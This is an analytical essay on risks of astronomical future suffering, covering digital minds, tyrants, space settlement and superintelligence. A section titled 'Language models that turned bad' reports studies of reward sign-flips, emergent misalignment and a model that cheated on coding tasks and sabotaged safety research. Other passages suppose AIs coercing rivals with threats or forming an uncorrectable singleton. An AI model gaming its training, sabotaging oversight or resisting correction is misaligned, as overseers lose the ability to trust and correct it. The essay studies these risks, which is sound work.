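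The best temperament might also vary with the job. Relaxed people might be better at designing buildings, and anxious people at checking them for faults. If unhappy minds were better at only a tenth of all jobs, a supercluster with Bostrom's 10<sup>38</sup> simulated humans could still have 10<sup>37</sup> unhappy ones.

People can be content even in bad conditions. Sotala and Gloor cite research in which slum dwellers reported more satisfaction with their lives than one might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters still took joy in her surviving son, who was about to start work at a bakery. But being satisfied with one's life is different from feeling good moment to moment, and people don't adapt to everything. The happiness from marriage or a new job tends to fade, whereas disability, divorce or the death of a spouse can make people permanently less happy.

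These are facts about evolved minds, and an engineer might be able to change them. DiGiovanni says this kind of s-risk is unlikely if it is very easy to design digital workers who suffer little or not at all. If designing them is difficult, some employers won't bother. Cultured meat is an imperfect comparison because a manufacturer can make meat without the chicken's mind, but an employer may be paying for the worker's mind.

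Slavery is the more worrying precedent. Traders shipped close to 12 million Africans across the Atlantic because their labour was profitable. DiGiovanni says that slaveholders generally didn't intend the suffering they caused, apart from corporal punishment. But punishment was one of the ways they forced people to work. Similarly, an employer who found that fear made uploads work harder might come to rely on it.

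Without a law against creating unhappy workers, employers who refused to create them would lose business to those who did. Such a law could solve the problem if it applied to everyone. Scott Alexander (2014) gives the example of a world in which every country halves its military and spends the savings on infrastructure. Nearly everybody would be better off, but no country has an incentive to go first. An authority that could enforce such agreements would help, but people who would misuse its power might gain control of it.

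### Sadists and fanatics

A ruler could also cause suffering deliberately, as well as a side effect of other goals. DiGiovanni draws on Althaus and Baumann's (2020) work on malevolent traits, namely Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. These traits tend to occur together, which suggests that people who enjoy hurting others may also be unusually manipulative and eager for power. If so, they would be more common among rulers than in the general population. For example, if 1% of people were malevolent and each was ten times as likely as other people to become a ruler, about 9% of rulers would be malevolent.

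The factor of ten is only an illustration. We can't infer who becomes a dictator from correlations between personality traits in ordinary people, and a reputation for cruelty can also drive away allies. But there have been enough cruel dictators to make the danger credible, and advanced technology could remove two limits on what they can do. Tyrants have always died or lost power eventually, but a ruler with an unlimited lifespan or machines that carry out his wishes might stay in control indefinitely. Death has also always limited how long a victim can be tortured. Sotala and Gloor describe a society that keeps criminals alive to punish them forever, and another that heals its slaves after each injury so that their owners can hurt them again.

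Many societies have enjoyed public cruelty. Romans watched gladiators fight, some of them convicted criminals. Most people today would be horrified by such a show, but many still believe that those who commit terrible crimes deserve to suffer, even when this neither deters anyone nor reforms the criminal. DiGiovanni notes that this belief has been common throughout history, so it may well survive into the far future. A dictator could exploit it by inflicting extreme punishments on rule-breakers, partly to display power.

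Fanatics may be more dangerous than sadists in a very large civilisation. A sadist might be satisfied with a thousand victims, because he can only watch so many. Someone who believes that every sinner deserves to suffer will want to punish more people as the population grows, and may see doing so as a duty. Gottlieb makes a similar distinction between people who enjoy causing suffering and those who believe, because of their ideology, that they are doing the right thing.

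The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is one example of how fanatics have treated people under their power. According to research that Sotala and Gloor cite, it punished "impure thoughts" with rituals amounting to torture, and it kidnapped, drugged or killed people who tried to leave. Its members could at least hide their thoughts, but digital subjects might not be able to if their ruler could read their minds directly.

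The main reason for doubt is that few people want others to suffer on a huge scale. A fanatic also has to win power, keep it against rivals and keep the same beliefs for centuries. Fanatical movements have often split or softened within a few generations. The worst scenarios therefore depend on some technology that keeps a ruler's values from changing, and on nobody more humane getting it first.

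### War between distant settlements

A single cruel government could oppress many worlds, but having no common government could also be dangerous. Phil Torres (2018) argues that colonising space would produce astronomical amounts of suffering, and the political scientist Daniel Deudney (2020) regards ambitious expansion into space as a threat to humanity's survival. Both expect settlers to diverge in body, culture and belief until they seem like aliens to each other, and both expect more war. With no authority to keep the peace, a settlement that distrusts its neighbours might attack them first.

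Distance makes it hard to maintain a common authority. Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler's analysis of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, which suggests that a government can't function if messages take more than about three months to reach its territory or if an army takes more than about six. Mars is within these limits, since the probe Mariner 7 got there in 128 days in 1969. The star nearest to the Sun is outside them, because even light takes 4.2 years to get there. A governor there who asked Earth for help against a revolt would wait more than eight years for a reply.

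But the same distance would protect settlements from each other. An army that takes decades to arrive would struggle to conquer anyone, and the defenders may have changed beyond recognition by then. Destroying a distant enemy is easier than ruling one. Deudney worries about asteroids, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from a planet can also push one towards it.

Gottlieb replies that settlements throughout the solar system would also make it easier to intercept natural asteroids, so we have to compare the two effects. This is true, but the comparison probably doesn't favour him. Asteroids large enough to threaten humanity's survival hit Earth only once in many millions of years. Even a one-in-a-million chance per year that somebody aims one at us would be a greater danger than the natural impacts the settlements could prevent.

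His reply to the worry about settlers becoming alien is stronger. People may alter their bodies and minds whether or not they leave Earth, and trying dangerous technologies in remote laboratories might be safer. He concedes that growing differences between distant settlements could be a real problem. He mentions *The Expanse*, a series of novels in which people from the asteroid belt bombard Earth with asteroids, but warns against putting much weight on fiction.

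War could cause astronomical suffering only if it lasted for a very long time or the winners enslaved or tortured the losers. An asteroid that kills everybody on a planet within minutes is a catastrophe, but most of what it destroys is future life, which might have been happy. Tomasik points out that an advanced civilisation might also simulate many possible battles in detail before fighting one. If the simulated soldiers were conscious, most of the suffering might occur in the simulations.

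Milan Ćirković (2019) answered Torres by arguing that wild animals on Earth and elsewhere would go on suffering if humanity stayed at home and died out. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* quotes his argument and finds its point unclear. The argument supports settling space only if settlers would help those animals.

When pressed, Gottlieb tentatively says that we should colonise space, but his answer depends partly on how much weight suffering gets. In an example he takes from Marko Kovic, ten billion people on Earth live about as well as we do, two billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems because terraforming failed, and 500,000 on Mars are sicker still because of radiation. Gottlieb thinks that, on most reasonable moral theories, this is better than a solar system with people only on Earth, provided that the people on Venus and Mars have lives worth living. Someone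 who counts suffering double would disagree if, say, each life on Venus contained 50 units of happiness and 30 of suffering.

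## How a superintelligence could cause or prevent vast suffering

People might lose control of the future to a superintelligence, an artificial system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Sotala and Gloor describe three ways such a system could cause astronomical suffering even if hurting anyone isn't one of its goals. It could build workers that feel pain, run simulations whose inhabitants suffer, or pursue a distorted version of what people value. They also argue that a superintelligence with the right goals could prevent nearly all the other dangers.

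### Suffering subroutines

Suppose a superintelligence aims to cover as many planets as possible with solar panels. It can't direct all the work from one place over such distances, so it builds mining robots and programs that plan routes and assign jobs. A robot that catches its arm in a drill must pull the arm out at once and avoid the drill afterwards. Pain makes animals react this way. If the AI uses pain for the same purpose, it has created suffering subroutines, which are processes inside a larger system that can themselves suffer.

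Sotala and Gloor note that something like pain exists in a wide variety of animals, and that the US National Research Council's committee on laboratory animals considers all vertebrates capable of it. They infer that pain may be the simplest way to serve its function. This is weak evidence, since vertebrates share an ancestor and may all have inherited pain from it. Evolution also works by small changes to existing nervous systems, while an engineer can design a system from scratch. A thermostat corrects a room's temperature without feeling cold, but it has only one task. A robot that must learn from its injuries on an unfamiliar planet may need something much closer to an animal's mind.

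The AI in this example has no reason to avoid causing pain if doing so uses the fewest resources. Humans evolved empathy because they lived among others whose help they needed. A superintelligence without equals would not need such help, and would care about its workers' feelings only if its goals included them.

A superintelligence's workers might also feel fear and pain but little joy. According to the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking, whereas joy leads to play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a superintelligence might have little use for joy if it met all its workers' needs and wanted to keep them under its control. If the workers felt no happiness at all, their existence would be bad at any exchange rate k. Curiosity could make workers better at their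 jobs, but the AI might not need every worker to be curious if it could copy what one had learned to all the others.

A superintelligence that cares about some minds could still create suffering subroutines if its programmers taught it to care only about humans, or only about minds that closely resemble human ones. A classical utilitarian AI might also create them to avoid delay. On Bostrom's estimate for biological humans, rounded up, each second of delay in settling space means 10<sup>14</sup> fewer potential lives. Spending an extra day to design robots that feel no pain would therefore mean almost 10<sup>19</sup> fewer happy lives. A classical utilitarian AI would start with the painful design unless that created about as many lives of equally intense suffering. An AI that gave suffering ten times as much weight (k = 10) would tolerate a tenth as many. Most people would gladly wait a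 day, which is why Sotala and Gloor blame this outcome on an AI that refuses to cooperate with other moral views.

The amount of suffering would depend on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. Suppose the solar panel project uses a trillion small control programs that learn from damage and a thousand planners with detailed models of themselves. If learning from damage is enough for suffering, there could be a trillion victims. If suffering requires a model of oneself, as some philosophers think, there would be at most a thousand. The control programs might also suffer much less intensely than the planners, so counting them equally could be a mistake.

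### Mind crime

A superintelligence that deals with people has to predict what they will do. Suppose it wants to know how a city would react to a famine. It could simulate the city 10,000 times, starve the inhabitants in slightly different ways, record the results and delete the simulations. Bostrom calls this "mind crime" if the simulated people are conscious. The AI would starve them only because it wants an accurate forecast, and removing the hunger would spoil the experiment.

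People might run such simulations too, but a superintelligence could do so on a much larger scale and without a colleague who objects. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin point out that electronic circuits are so much faster than neurons that a digital mind could conceivably have many lifetimes of experience within hours. At a million times human speed, eighty years would take 42 minutes, and one computer could simulate about 34 such lives a day.

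Like human researchers, a superintelligence might often need only simple models that feel nothing. It would need the most detail when predicting how a particular person would respond to something new, such as an unusual offer. An AI that didn't care about suffering would use whatever method took the fewest resources. Mind crime would therefore be common only if the accurate model of a person that takes the fewest resources is often a conscious mind.

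The AI's makers could also cause vast suffering by being too generous. Sotala and Gloor imagine the makers telling the AI to give every living human a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If eight billion people each got a star and one in a million were a sadist, sadists would own 8,000 stars. On Bostrom's figures, a single star could power about 10<sup>25</sup> simulated human minds. The AI would be doing what its makers asked, and they may have meant to protect everyone's freedom.

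### Flawed realisation and the near miss

The third danger arises when an AI gets human values mostly right. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so researchers have proposed AIs that learn values from human behaviour and writing, or work out what people would want if they knew more. But people have held values that most of us now find absurd. Sotala and Gloor note that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" sexual dreams. An AI that gave such values too much weight would leave women in pain to protect their modesty. It might also adopt the old belief that criminals deserve to suffer, and keep punishing them for as long as stars exist.

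Flawed realisation requires the weakest assumption about consciousness. An AI with nearly human values would fill space with minds on purpose, and it might make them biological to be sure they were conscious. The danger would therefore remain even if computers could never feel anything.

A near miss is an AI with almost the right goals whose small error makes the result worse than an unrelated goal would. Suppose four different AIs each have enough resources to support a million lives:

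- One has the unrelated goal of making solar panels and creates a single suffering subroutine.
- Another shares our values but forgets about one person in a thousand.
- Another wants people to live as long as possible, whether or not they enjoy it.
- The last has a complete description of what we value and, because of a mistake in its program, tries to achieve the opposite.

| AI's goal | Happy lives | Miserable lives | Value at k = 1 | Value at k = 3 |
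|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Our values, minus a minority | 999,000 | 1,000 | 998,000 | 996,000 |
| Long lives, happy or not | 300,000 | 700,000 | −400,000 | −1,800,000 |
| The opposite of our values | 0 | 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | −3,000,000 |

The solar panel AI does little harm because it has hardly any use for minds. The others use all their resources for minds, so a mistake about how those minds should live affects almost everything they create.

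Some errors of this kind are better than an unrelated goal. The AI that forgets a minority is far better than the solar panel AI unless k is above 1,000, although someone who gives extreme suffering lexical priority would disagree. The comparison also assumes that unrelated goals lead to few suffering subroutines. If solar panels required 10,000 miserable workers, the solar panel AI would cause ten times as much suffering as the AI that forgot a minority.

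A superintelligence could make such a mistake even though it would understand that its makers wanted people to be happy, because understanding what they wanted wouldn't change its own goal. A lawyer can likewise know exactly what a dead client meant to write in his will and still enforce what he did write. An AI that also had the goal of letting its makers correct it would be much safer, at least for as long as they could notice the error.

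The most extreme case is an AI with the opposite of our values. Let V be the AI's measure of how good a world is, with a paradise at 100, an empty universe at 0 and a universe of torture at −100. An AI that maximises V creates the paradise. If someone accidentally puts a minus sign in front of V, the universe of torture scores 100 and the AI creates that instead. If the programmers had left everything worse than an empty universe out of the measure, the same mistake would lead to an empty universe. Sotala and Gloor discuss this safeguard and several others.

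### Language models that turned bad

Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI describe a real mistake like this minus sign in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue texts in ways that people rated highly, and a bug reversed the sign of the reward. A reversed reward would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from ordinary text, so the model still wrote fluent English. The researchers had told the human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon learned to write only that. The team was asleep and didn't notice until training had finished.

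This shows that a single mistake can turn a system towards what its makers least want, even though the system still works. The result depends on what the raters disliked most, which here was obscenity, and nobody was hurt. GPT-2 could only write text, and the researchers could see the problem immediately and start again. A reversed sign in a far more capable system would probably be just as obvious in early tests. An error would be more dangerous if it appeared only once nobody could switch the system off, but we can learn little from the GPT-2 accident about how likely that is.

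A later discovery may be more relevant, because nobody had to reverse a sign. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. When they then asked it a selected set of questions about other things, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples said they wanted insecure code for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something about the character of whoever writes such code, as well as how to write it.

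Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, even in very small models. Researchers at OpenAI traced it to a pattern of activity inside the model associated with villainous characters, and found that training on a few hundred good examples could undo it. At Anthropic, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged safety research in some trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed prevented most of this.

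These experiments suggest that a model that has learned what people consider good has also learned what they consider bad, and that a little training can shift it from good towards bad. This makes a near miss in which an AI's values are reversed somewhat more plausible than it seemed when people imagined AI goals as formulas. But Betley's model still answered normally most of the time, even on questions chosen to bring out the effect, and it didn't consistently pursue suffering or any other goal. A superintelligence that behaved like this would be erratic and dangerous, but it might not keep causing suffering for billions of years.

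### Threats between AIs

An AI with no interest in suffering might still create it to pressure an AI that cares. Suppose the solar panel AI and a compassionate AI both want the same group of stars. The solar panel AI could threaten to create a vast number of suffering minds unless the other withdraws. The more the compassionate AI cares, the more the threat can make it give up. Sotala and Gloor therefore warn that giving an AI the goal of reducing suffering could tempt its rivals to create suffering.

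A threat leads to suffering only if someone carries it out. The compassionate AI can prevent that by giving in, or by being known never to give in, which makes threatening it pointless. The worst case is when the two AIs misjudge each other. Suppose the compassionate AI would lose 10 units of what it values by withdrawing, and 40 if the threatened suffering occurred. It should withdraw if it thinks the threat has more than a one in four chance of being real. If it wrongly puts the chance at one in ten, it refuses, and the other AI may create the suffering to protect its reputation.

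Very intelligent systems might avoid such mistakes. They could perhaps inspect each other's programs, and since carrying out a threat usually uses up resources, two rivals would both prefer to divide space between them. But human governments also prefer a settlement to a war, and they still fight when they misjudge each other's strength or can't trust each other's promises. Nobody knows whether superintelligences would have the same difficulty.

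A rival could try to coerce a compassionate AI by threatening to make other minds suffer. The threat would work as long as the compassionate AI believed those minds could suffer. If it couldn't tell a real mind from an imitation, the rival could make the same threat with imitations that feel nothing. If better knowledge of consciousness let it tell them apart, only a threat of real suffering would work.

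### The singleton as a remedy

Bostrom uses the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This could be a world government, or it could arise if people everywhere came to share the same values. Sotala and Gloor don't expect either of these soon, and think a singleton is most likely to form through a superintelligence. A superintelligence with the right goals could stop almost everything that might produce vast suffering in a civilisation without a common authority. It could forbid companies to use unhappy digital workers, stop sadists before they hurt anyone, prevent wars between settlements, and help wild animals on every planet it reached. It would have no rivals to threaten it unless it met aliens, and it would avoid creating suffering subroutines and cruel simulations of its own.

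Distance would be less of an obstacle for a superintelligence than for a human government. The superintelligence could send a copy of itself to every settlement, and the copies would make the same decisions without waiting for orders. This would work only if the copies kept the same goals for millions of years while adapting to very different places.

The greatest risk is that the singleton has the wrong goals, because nobody could correct it. Suppose the future would contain 100 units of suffering without a singleton, 1 unit under a good singleton, and 1,000 under a bad one. A singleton would then reduce expected suffering only if it had more than a 90% chance of being good. If the bad singleton would cause 10,000 units, the chance would have to be above 99%. But if the bad singleton only made solar panels and caused 50 units, someone who wants to minimise suffering would prefer any singleton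 to none, even though the bad one would eliminate all future happiness and probably kill everyone alive.

The right goals are also unclear. Sotala and Gloor expect research on aligning AI with human values to reduce the risk of vast suffering, because most people don't want such suffering. But most people don't want chickens to suffer either, and they still buy the meat. An AI that faithfully served their preferences might treat digital minds as they treat chickens. To prevent suffering in general, a singleton would have to care about every being that can suffer, which humans have not yet managed to do.

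### Can AI systems suffer?

The danger from suffering subroutines and mind crime depends on whether computers can feel anything. One of the main arguments that they can is based on a thought experiment in which a woman's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. She would go on talking and behaving as before. If only biological brains could be conscious, her experience would have to fade or vanish at some point while she kept insisting that she could see and feel perfectly well, which many philosophers find hard to believe.

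A sceptic can reply that a neuron's behaviour may depend on its chemistry in ways no chip could copy. The argument is also about a perfect copy of a brain, whereas today's AI systems are networks trained to predict text and then to complete tasks. In a 2020 survey of philosophers of mind, the most popular view was that consciousness depends on how a system functions, but only 36% accepted or leaned towards it.

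Asking an AI system whether it suffers doesn't settle whether it does. A language model has been trained on millions of descriptions of pain and can produce another whether or not it feels any. Its developers can also train it to claim or deny that it has feelings. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey tested whether models can report on their own internal states. He added the internal pattern for a concept, such as shouting, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model identified the concept about 20% of the time. So a model's reports about itself sometimes depend on its internal states, but this is far from showing that it feels pain.

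Developers disagree about how seriously to take the question. Anthropic started a research programme on the welfare of its models in 2025 and has published welfare assessments of them. It also let some models end abusive conversations, though it said it was highly uncertain whether they had any moral status. It repeated this uncertainty in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence of consciousness in current systems, and urged developers not to build AI that seems conscious. Both companies have a commercial interest in how people see their products, so these statements are better evidence of company policy than of what the systems feel.

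The subject remains marginal in AI safety research. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on dangers from AI, mentions digital slavery and suffering simulations in an optional note.

### What experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) contains the most detailed forecasts. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad questioned 67 people, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, but asked participants to consider only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, which excludes very simple suffering subroutines.

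The median participant thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% likely that someone will create one. The median probabilities for particular dates were:

| Created by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

For 2040, the median estimate was about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI experts, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, but only 15% among the seven forecasters. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that people who find digital minds likely or important were probably more willing to take part. They point to a larger survey of AI researchers and the American public, in which the median respondent in both groups gave a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. The agreement makes it less likely that the date merely reflects who answered, though it could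 also mean that researchers know little more about consciousness than anyone else.

Participants considered simulated brains the most promising kind of digital mind in principle, at 88%, compared with 70% for machine learning systems. This fits the view that detailed simulations of people are more likely to suffer than programs that assign jobs to robots. But participants thought machine learning would probably produce the first digital mind, because companies are investing heavily in it.

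For the questions about welfare, Caviola and Saad asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system created by 2040. Participants rated the overall welfare of all digital minds ten years later, from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as roughly neutral. The median rating was 5 and the average was 4.4, and 20% expected welfare to be negative overall.

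Those who expected a positive balance thought companies might design contented minds because they would work better, or the minds could modify themselves to avoid pain. The pessimists worried about boring work and a lack of legal protection. Some thought training might be painful, since it relies on something like reward and punishment. The median participant expected only a tenth of all digital welfare to occur before the systems are released, because companies could run so many copies afterwards. A few thought the strongest feelings might all come from training.

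A slightly positive balance is not reassuring to someone who gives suffering extra weight. If digital minds had 55 units of happiness and 45 of suffering, a classical utilitarian would count a gain of 10, but counting suffering double (k = 2) gives a loss of 35. Participants also rated only the first ten years after the first digital mind. They expected digital minds' collective capacity for welfare to match that of a billion humans within five years. Although very large by present standards, that population would be tiny compared with that of a settled galaxy.

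Participants' expectations about how people would respond to digital minds may be more worrying. The median participant thought humans would create only 37% of digital minds intentionally. Participants also expected the public to underestimate how much these minds could suffer or feel pleasure. Even well-meaning people and companies can't look after a mind they don't know they have created.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI, including "AI welfare and rights". The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and can revise their own, and ran for three rounds in late 2025. Only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity. Forty-eight did so for AI welfare, compared with 163 for the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach their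 decisions.

The study's main result is that experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 5% for each of the 24 risks, even if governments and companies take practical precautions. This figure should not be read as the chance of a catastrophe for AIs. The examples of a catastrophe included a million human deaths and a loss of 100 billion dollars, and none of the ten types of harm on the scale was a harm to AI systems. For harm to AIs, experts were instructed to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate.

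Many experts found AI welfare difficult to rate, and when asked who was responsible for the risk, they disagreed about whether the victims were AIs or humans. Saeri and colleagues therefore left AI welfare out of their main figures, but they warn that its low ratings don't mean experts consider it unimportant.

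## Whether the future will hold more happiness than suffering

A negative-leaning utilitarian should want humanity to survive if she expects more than k units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Estimates of this ratio vary enormously. In a footnote to their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor report that some notable effective altruists have privately put the ratio at 1,000,000 to 1. Others doubt that a typical future would be good. Nobody has data on the far future, so both sides argue from what people want, what technology has done so far, and the resources it might take to produce pleasure and pain.

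### What people want

Optimists point out that nearly everyone wants to be happy, most people would like others to be happy too, and hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) generalize this argument by comparing what future agents will want for the world with what we would want after ideal reflection. Future agents might share our aims, care about things that don't matter to us, or value exactly what we find bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the last is unlikely to be common, because very few of all possible goals are the exact opposite of ours. Powerful agents should therefore tend to improve the future by our standards when they affect it deliberately.

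The optimists' second premise is that technology makes it easier to help others. Someone who finds an injured stranger on the road can now call an ambulance and leave within ten minutes, when once she would have had to carry him home and nurse him. If helping keeps getting easier, even people who care only a little about others will do a lot of good.

But technology also makes it easier to harm others without caring. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) write in *No Easy Eutopia* that the suffering from animal farming may offset most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far, and that the world may therefore be no better overall than it was centuries ago. This conclusion depends on how much a chicken's suffering counts compared with a human's. But farming shows that decent motives don't prevent suffering that people would rather not think about. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that the side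 effects of future agents' actions could outweigh the intended effects.

Good intentions could also increase suffering directly. Groups that want many descendants tend to outgrow groups that don't, so the people who settle space will probably favour creating more life. They may create many beings who suffer, even if they act out of love for life. Someone who gives suffering a lot of weight can't assume that better-informed people would agree with her about whether to create such beings.

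### Minds built for pleasure

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, gives optimists a way to accept that many workers or animals might suffer as a side effect. He imagines computers designed to produce as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy ("hedonium") and others designed to produce as much pain as possible ("dolorium"). A mind designed for some other task would produce far less of either. If a civilisation spends a significant share of its energy on hedonium or dolorium, a hedonistic utilitarian can ignore almost everything else. The value of the future is then roughly

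h × (energy spent on hedonium) − d × (energy spent on dolorium),

where h and d are the units of pleasure and pain that each produces per unit of energy. By default, Shulman expects h and d to be equal, since pleasure and pain seem to make similar demands on memory and reflection. The future is then good overall if the civilisation spends moderately more on hedonium than on dolorium. Even weak benevolence might achieve that, or some people might turn themselves into hedonium out of self-interest.

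Suppose a civilisation has 1,000 units of energy. It uses 10 on hedonium, which produces 1,000 units of happiness per unit of energy, and 1 on dolorium, which produces suffering at the same rate. The other 989 go to miserable workers, who produce one unit of suffering per unit of energy. The total is 10,000 units of happiness and 1,989 of suffering. A classical utilitarian would welcome this future even though nearly 99% of the energy goes to miserable workers, and so would anyone whose weight on suffering relative to happiness, k, is below about 5.

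Psychologists have found that bad events usually affect people more than comparable good ones, which they summarize as "bad is stronger than good". This is one reason to doubt that h equals d. Shulman answered that natural selection may have made pain stronger than pleasure in animals, but an engineer who wants as much pleasure as possible has no reason to copy this. A commenter objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pain may be easier to produce than pleasure. Shulman replied that evolution tied pain to bodily damage, and artificial minds don't need that connection.

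These replies remove a reason to think pain takes less energy to produce than pleasure, but they don't show that the two take equal amounts. Knutsson doubts that the comparison makes sense. We couldn't say whether fear or pride takes more energy to produce without first knowing what counts as one unit of each, and he thinks we have the same problem with pleasure and pain. He adds that Shulman counts only the energy needed to run the hardware, though pain machines might be easier to invent or cheaper to build than pleasure machines.

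Happiness and suffering could also be equal in total but differ in intensity. The most efficient hedonium might consist of a huge number of mild pleasures, while the most efficient dolorium might consist of a smaller number of agonies. This makes no difference to a classical utilitarian, but it would be decisive for someone who gives extreme suffering priority over everything else. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions whether the best pleasure could be as intense as the worst suffering, and tranquilists share this doubt.

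The larger uncertainty is whether anyone would build much hedonium. Many people say they wouldn't enter a machine that gave them only pleasant experiences, so they might not want to fill galaxies with such machines. Another commenter on Shulman's essay pointed out that in open competition, groups that spend their energy on expanding will outgrow those that spend it on bliss. The same commenter expected hedonium and dolorium to appear together, because threatening to torture minds works only against someone who cares about them. Shulman asked whether such threats would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. His question has some force, because people have to keep their promises to stay trusted, whereas a threat that works never has to be carried out.

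### Extrapolating from the present

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also take a more concrete approach and imagine today's world spread across many planets. They think the average human life is probably good, since most people say they are fairly content and suicide accounts for only 1.7% of deaths in the United States. The suicide rate is weak evidence, though, because evolution would make us cling to life even if it were bad. They think the average life on a factory farm is probably bad. They are very uncertain about wild animals' lives, but think these may be bad on balance.

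The totals of happiness and suffering depend on how much each kind of being counts. For each human there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, around 10,000 wild vertebrates, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the number of animals per human to fall, but not necessarily enough to make animals unimportant. In their model, the future is good if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number.

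Whether total welfare is positive or negative can depend on how we weight humans and insects by their neurons. Suppose there are 100,000 insects for each human, a human has a million times as many neurons as an insect, and humans are as happy as insects are miserable. If we weight by neuron count, the insects together matter a tenth as much as the human, so the total is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If we weight by the square root of neuron count, one human matters only a thousand times as much as one insect. The insects together then matter a hundred times as much as the human, and the total is 1 − 100 = −99. Nobody knows whether either method is right.

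Humans might help wild animals, which would give people who care most about suffering a reason to want humanity to survive. But humans might also spread wildlife to other planets. A one in a million chance of spreading it to a million planets like Earth would, in expectation, add another Earth's worth of wild animals. Even a small chance of this could therefore cancel the benefit of ending all wild animal suffering on Earth.

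Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settling space looks good on most views that judge outcomes by welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority. They think its expected value would be negative only on views that give relatively strong priority to preventing bad things. This modest conclusion rests more on the argument from motives than on the extrapolation.

### Why it might go badly

Pessimists argue that a good future needs many things to go right. Suppose it needs peace, a wise government, humane treatment of digital minds and seven other things, each with an independent 90% chance. The chance of getting all ten is about 35%. One serious failure may be enough to make the future bad. Someone who cared only about happiness could reply that bliss is no more complicated than agony, so this argument is stronger for people who think a good life needs more than pleasure. Hurka, for example,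 thinks that a world of intense but mindless pleasure would not be very good, whereas a world of intense physical pain would be very bad. On that view, if future people filled one galaxy with mindless pleasure and another with equally intense pain, the pain would count for much more.

Althaus and Gloor argue that even if each route to vast suffering is unlikely, the chance that at least one of them happens may be fairly high. With ten independent routes at 3% each, that chance is about 26%. People tend to underestimate such combined probabilities, and sometimes judge "A or B" to be less likely than A alone. But the same arithmetic also applies to happiness. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that there may also be many routes to accidental happiness, such as workers who happen to enjoy their jobs. And the routes to disaster aren't independent, since a government that protected digital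 minds would close several of them at once.

Pessimists also suspect that optimists are biased. People overestimate the chance of good events and of events they want to happen. Althaus and Gloor add that thinking about vast suffering all day is demotivating and can lead to depression, while working towards a utopia is inspiring. Survival also appeals to our concern for ourselves and our families. These biases are real, but we can't tell from them how far to adjust an estimate. Researchers who spend their careers on worst cases may have the opposite bias, because people tend to think that what they study is important.

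### A million to one?

Althaus and Gloor nevertheless think that the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is greater than one, and "plausibly quite a bit larger than that", if extreme happiness and extreme suffering are weighted equally. This is a significant concession, because they are arguing for work on s-risks. On their estimate, a classical utilitarian has reason to want humanity to survive.

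Critics reject the estimate that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering by a million to one, because it leaves almost no room for ignorance. Suppose a good future would contain as much happiness as a bad one would contain suffering, and we give the bad one a 1% chance. Even if nobody suffers in the good future, the ratio is only 99 to 1. To get a million to one, we would have to be more than 99.9999% sure that the bad future won't happen. Few people can claim that much confidence about next year's elections, and the next billion years are much harder to predict.

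An optimist could answer that if people produce happiness deliberately and suffering only by accident, a good future might hold 10,000 times as much happiness as a bad one holds suffering. Even with a 1% chance of the bad future, the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering would then be almost a million to one. But that assumes that people build a lot of hedonium (matter optimized for happiness) and hardly anyone ever builds dolorium (matter optimized for suffering), and small doubts about either assumption would greatly reduce the ratio.

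A high ratio also doesn't mean that the future will probably be good. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. Ninety-nine of them each contain 1 unit of happiness and 2 of suffering, and the last contains 5,000 units of happiness and no suffering. The expected ratio is about 26 to 1, even though 99 of the 100 futures are bad.

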